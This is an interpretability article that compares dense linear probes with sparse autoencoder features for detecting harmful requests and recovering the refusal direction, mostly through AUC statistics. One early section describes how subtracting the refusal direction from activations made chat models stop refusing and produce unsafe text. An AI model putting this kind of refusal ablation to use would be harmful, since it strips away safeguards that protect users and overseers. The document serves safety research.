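# Can a single sparse feature recover the refusal direction? Linear probes and sparse autoencoders compared on harmful requests

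## Refusal directions, probes and sparse features

The refusal direction is a direction in a chat model's internal activations along which harmful and harmless requests differ. Adding or removing it changes whether the model refuses. Researchers usually find it by averaging activations over a few hundred requests. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that breaks activations into thousands of sparse features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept, such as a bridge or an error in code. If a model has one direction for refusal, and an SAE gives each of the model's concepts its own feature, then one feature should match the refusal direction or come close to it. Testing this requires a way to compare a single feature's score with that of the whole activation, and a clear definition of what counts as a match.

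### The residual stream and the direction r

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to this vector twice. Attention first adds information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network (the MLP) computes a second update from the result.

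x̃ = x + Attn(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so information that an early layer writes can still be readable many layers later. "Activation" here means this vector at a given layer and token.

The choice of token matters. Before a chat model receives a request, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's turn begins. The markers after the request are convenient tokens to choose because they are identical for every request and the model has already processed the whole request when it reaches them.

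The founding result comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They worked with 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model they took 128 harmful instructions from existing safety test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, averaged the activations within each group, and subtracted:

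r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This difference in means yields one candidate vector for every layer and every template token after the request, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on 32 further requests of each kind. They chose the vector whose removal lowered the odds of refusal most, provided that adding it raised refusal on harmless requests and removing it left the model's output on harmless requests nearly unchanged. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may only block the opening words of refusals. They did not consider how well a candidate separated harmful from harmless requests. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same method and selection rules.

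Removal means subtracting from each activation its component along r. With r̂ for r scaled to length 1,

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

at every layer and every token. Addition means x′ = x + r, at the one layer that r came from. With r removed, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests refused far fewer of them and produced unsafe text. With r added, they refused harmless requests too, including one about the health benefits of yoga. Scores on most general benchmarks barely moved when r was absent, which makes it unlikely that the removal simply broke the models.

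Arditi and colleagues call their paper "more of an existence proof" than a study of how best to extract such a direction, and they leave open what r stands for. It could be "refuse", "harm" or "danger". These are not equivalent, because a model can comply with a harmful request or decline a harmless one. Later researchers also dispute that there is a single refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several directions that control refusal independently, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports clearly different directions for 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance.

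### Dense probes

A dense probe is a linear classifier trained on all coordinates of the activation. It computes a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, score = w · x + b, and a high score means "harmful". The weights usually come from logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until the score, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, is as close as possible to 1 on the harmful training examples and 0 on the harmless ones. The vector w is a direction in activation space, at right angles to the boundary between the classes.

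One could also use r as a probe, with r · x as the score. The two directions generally differ, because the difference in means depends only on the centres of the two classes, while logistic regression, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, optimises the classification over all training activations. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and harm raises only the first. Request length, which is unrelated to harm in these data, shifts both coordinates equally. The difference in means points along the first coordinate. Logistic regression classifies better by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the effect of length. Its direction is 45 degrees from the difference in means and weights both coordinates equally in magnitude, even though harm does not affect the second.

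Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, state that with unlimited data and the same spread in both classes, logistic regression finds Σ⁻¹r, where r is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes (a table of how the coordinates vary together). They then added or subtracted each kind of direction while the model labelled statements as true or false. As probes, the two directions were about equally accurate, but the difference in means changed the model's labels more in seven of eight conditions. In one condition, they added each direction to false statements in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The difference in means scored 0.85 and logistic regression 0.33, on a scale where 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The advantage was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, and in some cases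 it reversed. *MURANO* (2026) repeated the 13-billion-parameter test with the difference in means and got 0.88.

The angle can also be large for refusals. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) measured 63 degrees between the probe direction and the difference in means in Qwen3-1.7B when the model declined questions it could not answer.

The direction that logistic regression finds depends on regularisation, a penalty on large weights whose strength the researcher sets. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that a truthfulness probe had training accuracy between 0.98 and 1.00 at every strength tried, but relied on different features depending on the strength. A dense probe is therefore a good measure of how much label information an activation holds, but a worse guide to which direction the model uses.

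### Sparse autoencoders

SAEs start from two hypotheses about how networks store concepts. One is that a concept corresponds to a direction, and how far the activation extends along it gives the concept's strength. The other, superposition, is that a network stores more concepts than it has coordinates, which is possible because a space of a few thousand dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than that. If both hold, single coordinates mean little, and a dictionary of the directions is more useful.

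An SAE learns such a dictionary from the activations alone. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder first computes an activation value for every feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector, bᵢ a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original activation as a weighted sum:

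x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i, the direction that the feature contributes when it is active, and c is a constant. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises feature activity so that only a few features are active on each token, and λ sets the balance between the two. To get sparsity, a TopK SAE instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE zeroes every feature below a learned threshold. None of these designs needs labels for harm or refusal, so any feature that helps separate harmful requests from harmless ones was learned only from the model's activations on text.

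The dictionaries are large. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries of about 32,000 to 128,000 features for activations with 2,048 to 5,120 coordinates, and 50 or 100 features are active at a time. Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 coordinates, range from 16,000 to a million features, according to the settings listed in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

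The reconstruction x̂ is never exact, and the difference x − x̂ is called the residual error. The Claude dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 19% and 23% unexplained for two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 features at layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B. This error puts SAEs at a disadvantage against dense probes, because a dense probe on x can use information in the error that no sum of the active decoder vectors can recover.

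SAEs attracted researchers who hoped that each feature would match one concept. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to both pictures and text, and others that relate to deception, bias and dangerous content. A feature for "this request is harmful" would fit well in that list. But features often fail to match single concepts, in ways directly relevant to refusal. A broad concept may split into many narrow features, such as one for weapons and another for fraud. A broad feature may also fail to activate on exactly those inputs where a narrower one activates instead, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls absorption. Enthusiasm for SAEs has cooled somewhat. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but Google DeepMind's accompanying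 post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, mentions that the team had by then deprioritised fundamental research on such tools.

### Scoring a feature

The usual measure for comparing a feature with a probe is the AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn harmful request scores above a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half. For example, if a feature has activations of 9, 4 and 0 on three harmful requests and 2 and 0 on two harmless ones, there are six pairs of a harmful and a harmless request. The harmful requests at 9 and 4 each score above both harmless ones, which makes four wins. The harmful request at 0 scores below the harmless one at 2 and ties with the one at 0. The four wins and the half point for the tie add up to 4.5 out of 6, an AUC of 0.75.

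An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means that every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one. Below 0.5, the feature tends to rank harmless requests above harmful ones, and reversing its sign subtracts the AUC from 1 (0.2 becomes 0.8). The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off and can be used to compare a probe with an SAE feature even if their scores are in different units. Ties need attention because a sparse feature is zero most of the time and so gives many requests the same score, which a dense probe rarely does.

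A single-feature probe uses the activation of one sparse feature as its score. It has no trained weights, only a choice of feature and sign. But choosing among tens of thousands of features is a kind of training, because the feature that scores best on a small sample does so partly by luck. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* follows the standard practice of selecting features on training data and reporting accuracy on test data.

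*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defines a k-sparse probe as a linear classifier with at most k non-zero coefficients, which places it between a probe on one feature and a probe on the full activation. The researcher first selects k units, for instance those whose average value differs most between the classes, or those that get the largest weights in a logistic regression with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. A second logistic regression on only the selected units then sets the final weights. With k = 1, the second step only rescales the feature, which either preserves or reverses the order of the requests, so the AUC equals that of the single-feature probe up to the choice of sign. Raising k to 2, 5 or 50 shows how many features are needed to match the dense probe.

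### What "recoverable from a single feature" can mean

The claim that one sparse feature recovers the refusal direction can mean any of three things, and authors do not always say which.

The claim that a single sparse feature recovers the refusal direction r can be about detection, geometry or cause. The detection claim is that the feature's activation separates harmful from harmless requests as well as the dense probe does, which the AUC measures. The geometric claim is that the feature's decoder vector points along r. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures this, and is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions have a cosine very close to 0. The causal claim is that changing the feature changes refusal in the way that changing r does. Testing it takes an experiment on the running model, with a control.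 *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), for example, compares its refusal directions with random directions matched in magnitude.

Whether a feature detects harm depends on its encoder vector eᵢ. Its geometry depends on its decoder vector dᵢ, which the SAE learns separately. Its causal effect depends on what the model's later layers do with dᵢ, which the SAE has no information about. Templeton and colleagues accordingly distinguish the claim that a concept is present whenever its feature is active from the claim that changing the feature changes the output.

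Even directions taken from the full activation can easily predict a behavior without causing it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested directions that predict when a model will give way. One had a probe score of 0.632, significantly better than its chance baseline, but removing it had no effect. Removing another, with a score of 0.778, cut the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points.

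A toy model shows the separation exactly. Its activation has two coordinates, and it refuses whenever the first is at least 1. All harmless requests are at (0, 0). There are four harmful requests, two at (1, 4) and two at (3, 4), and the model refuses them all. Here r is (2, 4). As in the real experiments, adding r to a harmless request produces a refusal, and removing the direction of r from the harmful requests stops every refusal. A hypothetical SAE has learned two features. Feature A equals the second coordinate, and its decoder vector is (0, 1). Feature B equals the first coordinate when that coordinate exceeds 2 and is zero otherwise, and its decoder vector is (1, 0).

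| | AUC | Cosine with r | Adding enough of its decoder vector to a harmless request | Setting it to zero on the harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1.0 | 0.89 | The model still answers | The model still refuses all four |
| Feature B | 0.75 | 0.45 | The model refuses | The model still refuses two of the four |

Feature A is a perfect detector and lies close to r, but it has no influence on refusal. Ranking features by AUC would select it anyway. Feature B carries the whole causal effect, although its AUC is mediocre and its cosine is modest. Even so, switching B off does not stop the refusals of the two requests at (1, 4), because B was never active on them. Removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation, whether or not B is active, would stop all four refusals. "Removing the feature" can therefore refer to two experiments with different results.

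Something similar happens in Kazei's study of Qwen3-1.7B, but the refusals there concern questions the model cannot answer, such as ones about recent events, rather than harmful requests, so the case is only a parallel. The SAE has 32,768 features, of which 50 are active at a time. Feature 4314 best separated refusals from wrong answers, but Kazei tested feature 2191 for a causal effect because it ranked near the top on several criteria together. Feature 2191 was active on every refusal but also on 49% of the wrong answers. As an on-off signal, it has an AUC of about 0.75 (its activation strength may do better), compared with 0.944 for the dense probe. The cosine between its decoder vector and the probe direction was only 0.16, where chance would give about 0.02.

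Adding that decoder vector nevertheless made a refusal opening the most likely first word of the reply on 30 out of 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, at about half the strength that the probe direction needed. Feature 14034, whose decoder vector favours words of apology, was active on 97% of refusals, but steering with it at the same strength produced no replies that opened with an apology. These results call for caution because the SAE came from the base version of the model, before chat training, and captured only about half of the variance. Also, only about a third of the replies that feature 2191 forced to open like a refusal went on to refuse, so the feature affects the first word more than the decision to refuse.

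## What single-feature AUC and feature counts can show in theory

The AUC of about 0.75 for feature 2191 in Kazei's study can be calculated from how often the feature was active, which was on 100% of the refusals and 49% of the wrong answers. We can work out much about single-feature AUCs with this kind of arithmetic before running a model. It is most useful when researchers score every feature in a dictionary and count how many pass a threshold. The examples here use a threshold of 0.8 and a dictionary of 16,384 features, the size of the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. They are simplified models, and real activations will match them only roughly.

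### The ceiling on a sparse feature

The activation of a sparse feature is never negative and usually zero. Suppose a feature is active on a share p of harmful requests. A harmful request with an activation of zero cannot score above any harmless one. At best it ties, which counts half. So even if the feature is zero on every harmless request,

AUC ≤ p × 1 + (1 − p) × ½ = (1 + p)/2

To reach 0.8, a feature has to be active on at least 60% of harmful requests, and to reach 0.95 on at least 90%.

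Now suppose that the feature is also active on a share q of harmless requests, and that only on or off matters. A random pair counts as a win if the feature is on for the harmful request and off for the harmless one, and as a tie if it is on for both or off for both. This gives

AUC = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (p − q)/2

With p = 0.60 and q = 0.02, the AUC is 0.79. In *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, Muschelli (2019) derives the same result, expressed as the average of sensitivity (p) and specificity (1 − q).

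Activation strength can change the result only for pairs in which the feature is active on both requests, which are a share pq of all pairs. In the example this share is 1.2%, so the AUC must lie between 0.784 and 0.796. For feature 2191 the share is 49%, and the AUC could be anything from 0.51 to 1. The on-off summary therefore nearly determines the AUC for a feature that is rarely active on harmless requests, but constrains it very little for one that is often active on both kinds.

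AUC also depends on how ties are counted. If they count as zero, the AUC of an on-off feature is p(1 − q), and the feature with an AUC of 0.79 drops to 0.59. Muschelli found that most statistical software counts ties as half, but one Stata command gave 0.364 where the other programs gave 0.604 on the same data. This setting can completely change the number of features above 0.8.

Two detectors with the same AUC can also catch very different shares of harmful requests at a low false positive rate. A feature that is active on 60% of harmful requests and on no harmless ones has an AUC of 0.80. A detector with the same AUC but bell-shaped scores catches only about 13% of harmful requests if it may flag no more than 1% of harmless ones. Real detectors show such differences even at high AUCs. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the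 safety classifier ShieldGemma had an AUC of 0.939 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, whereas WildGuard, with an AUC of 0.998, caught 99.6%.

This ceiling limits what a count of high-AUC features can show. Suppose an SAE with 16,384 features splits harm into ten narrow ones (weapons, fraud and so on), each active on a different tenth of harmful requests and never on harmless ones. Each of the ten has an AUC of (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, and the number of features above 0.8 is zero. But the sum of the ten activations is positive on every harmful request and zero on every harmless one, so its AUC is 1.0. A count of zero therefore refutes only the claim that one feature carries the information alone, not the claim that a small set of features carries it.

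Combining features also raises the false alarm rate. If each of the ten features is active on 2% of harmless requests, independently of the others, at least one is active on 18% of those requests (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Flagging a request when any of the ten is active then gives an AUC of 0.91, still far above the 0.54 of each feature alone.

This suggests that probes on more features should do better, as should probes on SAEs that keep more features active at a time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found both in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, averaging over 113 classification tasks on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Dictionary size made relatively little difference. The tasks ranged from front-page headlines to athletes' sports, so the ceiling is only one possible reason for these results.

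### What many good features add up to

If hundreds of features have an AUC above 0.8, each might hold different information, or they might all hold the same information. Their individual AUCs would be the same in both cases, so a large count doesn't show how much distinct information the features hold.

This is easiest to see with bell-shaped (Gaussian) scores that have the same spread in both classes. Let d′ be the distance between the class means in standard deviations. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one then has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, and the AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

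AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An AUC of 0.8 corresponds to d′ = 1.19.

Take n features that each have d′ = 1.19, and suppose that within each class every pair of them has correlation ρ. Adding up their scores multiplies the distance between the means by n, but multiplies the standard deviation only by √(n + n(n − 1)ρ). The sum therefore has

d′(sum) = 1.19 × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

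If the features are independent, ρ is 0 and ten of them have d′ = 1.19 × √10 = 3.76, which gives an AUC of 0.996. If ρ is 0.5, ten features reach an AUC of only 0.87 and a hundred reach 0.88, and adding more barely raises it. The fraction under the root is the number of independent features that the group is equivalent to. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, so a thousand features with correlation 0.5 do no better than two independent ones.

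Researchers who combine medical tests have seen the same effect. *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points* mentions a simulation in which the gain from combining markers shrank as their correlation rose, and was small at correlations of about 0.7 or higher. In the model here, ρ = 0.7 limits the combined AUC to 0.84.

Neuroscientists ask a similar question about neurons. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports simultaneous recordings of hundreds of neurons in the visual cortex of mice. Information about the direction of a moving image grew more slowly than the number of neurons because the neurons shared noise. The study predicts that tens of thousands of neurons, far fewer than the area contains, hold 95% of the information. Counting all the informative neurons could easily overstate how many the brain needs.

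However, shared noise limits the total only if part of it lies along the signal direction, as *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity*, a paper on the hippocampus, explains. In the example with ρ = 0.5, the shared noise raises or lowers all scores together, just as harm does, so no choice of weights can remove it. Noise that affects features differently from harm can be subtracted. Suppose one feature has an AUC of 0.80, a second has exactly 0.50, and their correlation within each class is 0.9. The second feature then measures mostly the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second from the first gives d′ = 1.19/√(1 − 0.9²) = 2.73, which is an AUC of 0.97. A count of features above any AUC threshold leaves out the second feature, although the gain from 0.80 to 0.97 depends on it.

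Finding out which case holds requires combining the features. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) does this on a task unrelated to harm, in which the small language model GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Logistic regression predicted GPT-2's failures from its SAE features, which were ranked by how much each differed between failures and successes.

| Input to the classifier | AUC |
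|---|---|
| Best feature | 0.839 |
| Top 10 features | 0.837 |
| Top 20 | 0.872 |
| Top 50 | 0.920 |
| Top 100 | 0.927 |
| Full activation, without the SAE | 0.929 |

The features ranked second to tenth added nothing to the first, as one would expect if they largely repeat it, but some lower-ranked features did add something. Ranking features by individual strength can therefore place near-copies of one signal above features that add new information.

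### How many features pass by chance

With few requests, a feature that has nothing to do with harm can score well by luck. The AUC is the same quantity as the Wilcoxon (or Mann–Whitney) statistic, a rank test from the 1940s, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, use this to give a formula for its standard error. With n₁ harmful and n₂ harmless requests and a true AUC of θ,

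SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁n₂)

Q₁ is the probability that two random harmful requests both score above one harmless request, and Q₂ the probability that one harmful request scores above two harmless ones. For a feature unrelated to harm, θ is ½. Among three requests whose scores come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest, so Q₁ and Q₂ are both ⅓. The formula then reduces to

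SE = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂))

With ten requests of each kind, the standard error is 0.132, so an AUC of 0.8 is only 2.3 standard errors above chance. The harmful requests can take 184,756 different sets of ranks among the 20, and 2,146 of these give an AUC of at least 0.8, so the exact probability is 1.16%. We should therefore expect about 190 of 16,384 unrelated features to pass. The table shows how fast this number falls.

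| Harmful + harmless requests | Standard error | Unrelated features expected at 0.8 or more | Typical AUC of the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 10 | 0.132 | 190 | 0.96 |
| 20 + 20 | 0.092 | about 7 | 0.84 |
| 50 + 50 | 0.058 | fewer than 0.01 | 0.72 |
| 100 + 100 | 0.041 | practically none | 0.66 |

The calculation assumes that scores have the same distribution in both classes and no ties. If the spreads differ, chance can produce more high AUCs. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, simulated two classes of 1,000 with the same centre but standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. The AUC averaged 0.5, but its standard deviation was 0.0155, whereas the simple formula gives 0.0129. The difference matters more in small samples. Suppose that ten harmless requests all have almost the same score and that each of ten harmful ones is equally likely to score above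 or below it. The AUC is then the share of harmful requests above that score. The probability that eight or more of the ten land above it is 56/1,024, or 5.5%, so about 900 of 16,384 such features would pass instead of 190.

Ties, by contrast, make a high AUC less likely to arise by chance. A feature that is active on 2% of requests of either kind can reach 0.8 only if it is active on at least six of ten harmful ones, and the odds against this are about 80 million to one. The figure of 190 fits features that are active on nearly every request. It is probably too high for a real dictionary, in which most features are zero most of the time.

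Independence affects how much the number of chance passes varies more than it affects the expected number. Suppose the 16,384 features form about 164 groups of 100 near-identical copies. The expected number of chance passes is still 190, but whole groups now pass or fail together. There is a 15% chance that no feature passes and a 30% chance that 300 or more do. Several hundred features above the threshold can therefore come from just three groups that passed by chance.

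Researchers usually deal with this by correcting for multiple testing. *VFUSE* (2026), which looks for signs of virulence in models of protein structure, computed an AUC for each of 12,288 SAE features, tested each feature with a Mann–Whitney test, and applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false positives among the reported features below 5%. The stricter Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. With 16,384 features, a feature's p-value must then be below 0.000003. Ten requests of each kind are too few for even a perfect feature to meet that threshold, because chance alone produces a perfect ranking once in 184,756 cases (p = 0.000005).

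### Why random directions can pass

With a hundred requests of each kind, sampling variation no longer explains a large feature count. But the count can still be large without any learned concept, because the classes may lie so far apart that almost any direction picks up some of the difference.

Suppose that activations vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 50 perpendicular directions, and that the means of harmful and harmless requests are 10 apart. A probe along r has d′ = 10 and an AUC that cannot be told from 1. A random direction at an angle to r picks up only part of this distance:

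d′ = 10 × cos(angle)

In 50 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and r averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√50 = 0.141. The d′ of a random direction therefore has a standard deviation of 1.41. An AUC above 0.8 requires a d′ above 1.19, which is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. About a fifth of random directions meet this threshold, or about 3,300 in a dictionary of 16,384. Around 150 of these would have an AUC above 0.99.

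A significance test would correctly confirm these AUCs, since each direction does separate harmful from harmless requests and would do so again on new requests of the same kind. But nobody trained these directions, and they correspond to no concept. They separate the requests because harm strongly affects the activation and every direction not at a right angle to r has a component along r.

The result depends heavily on the number of dimensions. If an activation of Gemma-2-2B varied equally in all of its 2,304 coordinates, the same distance of 10 between the class means would give random directions a d′ with a standard deviation of only 0.21, and none of the 16,384 would pass. The 50-dimensional example represents activations whose variation lies mostly in a much smaller space. The outcome depends on the squared distance between the class means divided by the total variance within a class,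 summed over all coordinates, which is 100/50 = 2 in the example. At a ratio of 1, about 1,900 random directions would pass, at ½ about 760, and at 0.1 one or two. (The approximation fails if a few directions hold most of the variance.) Anyone with the activations can compute this ratio, or directly count how many directions pass in a null dictionary of random directions.

Selected features can turn out to predict only slightly better than random ones. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) examines how well SAE features predict errors on multiple-choice questions. A classifier built on selected features, adapted from the earlier method HalluSAE, had an average AUC of 0.775 over 32 combinations of dataset, model and dictionary size. Controls that used random features had an average of 0.761. Without these controls, 0.775 would look like evidence that the selection had found features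 specific to errors.

### Picking the best, flipping the sign and pooling tokens

Three common analysis choices raise AUCs further. The most familiar is to score many features on a set of requests and report the best score on the same set. With ten requests of each kind, the best of 16,384 unrelated features typically reaches an AUC of 0.96 (table above), but its expected AUC on new requests is 0.5.

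Selection also inflates the measured AUC of features that do carry information. Take 1,000 independent features, each with a true AUC of 0.75, and 100 requests of each kind. The standard error is about 0.034, so around 70 of the features will measure above 0.8 and the best will measure around 0.85. With unlimited data, all of them would measure 0.75. The same inflation happens when researchers choose among layers or SAEs. For example, Kazei's main measure is how far the best of 29 layers beats the best of four classifiers that don't use activations. These classifiers use only the text of the question and, for two of them, labels such as its subject area. He points out that the measure would be slightly positive even if the activations held no signal, because chance raises a maximum over 29 more than a maximum over four, and he advises caution with margins of a couple of percentage points.

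Choosing a feature on one set of requests and scoring it on another removes the selection bias. Kantamneni and colleagues warn that picking the best of many SAEs by test AUC could make SAEs appear to beat ordinary probes when they do not. They instead used validation data to choose one method per task, then measured that method on test data. With ample, balanced training data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the candidates slightly lowered the average test AUC.

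Flipping the sign causes a smaller version of the same problem. A feature that ranks the classes the wrong way round is still useful, so it is reasonable to report the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, as *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* does for gene activity. But an unrelated feature then never scores below 0.5. With ten requests of each kind, its average AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.61, and the number of chance passes doubles from 190 to 380. The 3,300 random directions become 6,600. Some software flips the sign automatically. For the widely used R package pROC, *Frequently asked questions* explains that this flipping is why users find AUCs above 0.5 on randomised data, and the function's page on RDocumentation tells them to set the direction themselves in such tests. Choosing each feature's sign on the training requests avoids the problem. Flipping also changes what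 the count means, because the count then includes features that respond to harmless requests, such as a feature for recipes if the harmless set contains many.

Pooling means combining a feature's activations over all tokens of a request, usually by taking the maximum or the average. It can help a sparse feature a lot. For example, a feature that responds to the word "explosive" may be zero on the last token, but pooling includes its earlier activation, which raises p and therefore the ceiling. However, pooling also makes the score depend on the request's length. A feature that is active on 2% of all tokens, regardless of harm, is active at least once in 87% of requests with 100 tokens and in 18% of requests with ten. If the harmful requests are long jailbreak prompts and the harmless ones are short questions of these lengths, the on-off AUC of the maximum is ½ + (0.87 − 0.18)/2 = 0.84. Averaging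 over tokens reduces this only a little, to about 0.76 if the feature is equally strong whenever it is active.

A dense probe on the last token and a sparse feature pooled over the whole request differ in both the type of classifier and the tokens used, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. Kantamneni and colleagues use the last token for both in their main experiments. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that its probes performed substantially worse when they used all tokens of a passage than when they used only the last.

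### Why a dense probe should win on the training data

Before its threshold is applied, a sparse feature is a linear probe with the score eᵢ · x + bᵢ. A dense probe can reproduce any feature's pre-threshold score by setting its weights w to eᵢ and its constant b to bᵢ, and it can also use directions that no feature has. On the training data, the best possible dense probe must therefore have an AUC at least as high as that of the best pre-threshold score. Beating a single feature on that data does not show whether the SAE found the right concepts.

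The threshold accounts for another part of the gap. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) notes that the AUC stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores. ReLU is not strictly increasing, because it turns all negative scores into ties at zero. If a direction has Gaussian scores and an AUC of 0.80, a threshold that only 2% of harmless requests pass lets through about 19% of harmful requests and lowers the AUC to 0.59. The direction would need an AUC of about 0.95 before this threshold to reach 0.80 after it. The threshold would also reduce the number of random directions with an AUC above 0.8 from 3,300 to about 800.

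If a dense probe has an AUC of 0.99 and the best feature has 0.80, computing the feature's AUC before thresholding helps explain the gap. If that AUC is 0.95, most of the gap comes from the threshold setting activations to zero, and the feature's direction separates the classes nearly as well as the probe's. If it is 0.81, the feature's direction misses much of what separates the classes.

ReLU can occasionally raise the AUC. Suppose two harmful requests have pre-threshold scores of 3 and −2, and two harmless ones both have −1. The AUC is 0.5, because the request at 3 wins both comparisons and the one at −2 loses both. After ReLU, the second harmful request ties with both harmless ones and the AUC rises to 0.75. A TopK SAE differs more from a linear probe, because whether a feature stays active also depends on the strength of the other features on that token. *Investigating task-specific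 prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* used a TopK SAE with 64 active features and concluded that the TopK step destroys some information. The argument about dense probes therefore holds strictly only for pre-threshold scores, although exceptions like the four-request example should be rare in large samples.

A dense probe can also overfit. With 2,304 coordinates and only 200 training requests, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a training AUC of 1.0 is uninformative. Kazei reduces overfitting by first projecting the activation onto the 16 directions in which it varies most. The probe can then no longer reproduce every feature, because a feature's encoder vector may lie largely outside those directions.

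Testing on new requests of the same kind shows how much of the gap is overfitting. Requests from other sources, or written in another form, are a stronger test because directions that relied on quirks of the training set tend to fail on them. If a single feature scores below the dense probe on familiar requests but holds up better on unfamiliar ones, that is evidence that it tracks something more general. Many researchers hoped for this result, since a classifier limited to a few meaningful features has fewer ways to go wrong.

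Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on eight altered datasets, for example with sentences in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. SAE probes often did worse on these datasets than logistic regression on the full activation. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the eight selected features included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that a language model judged most relevant raised the AUC on the altered data by 0.024, so the training set had led to the selection of some irrelevant features.

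*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a result in favour of sparse features. It compares a dense probe trained on the full activation with a sparse classifier trained on features related to refusal, both using plain harmful and harmless requests. On a test set that also contained adversarial harmful requests, only the sparse classifier could tell these from the plain harmful ones. But labelling both kinds as harmful is a mistake only if the probe is meant to predict whether the model will refuse, rather than to detect harm. A test on unfamiliar requests is therefore informative only once it is clear which label the probe should predict.

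### What a large count establishes

Suppose that 3,000 of 16,384 features have an AUC above 0.8 on a hundred harmful and a hundred harmless requests, with signs fixed beforehand and no pooling. Sampling chance cannot produce this, so the two sets of requests must differ in a way that affects a large part of the dictionary. Someone building a detector could start from many different features.

A count of 3,000 passing features does not show that the model represents harm in 3,000 separate pieces, or that a detector needs all of them. The features may be near-copies of one signal and reach an AUC of only 0.88 together, or they may be independent, in which case ten are enough for 0.996. They may also pass for the same reason random directions do. These cases could all produce the same count, but we can distinguish them using the correlations between features within each class, the AUC of k-sparse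 probes as k grows, and the count from a null dictionary.

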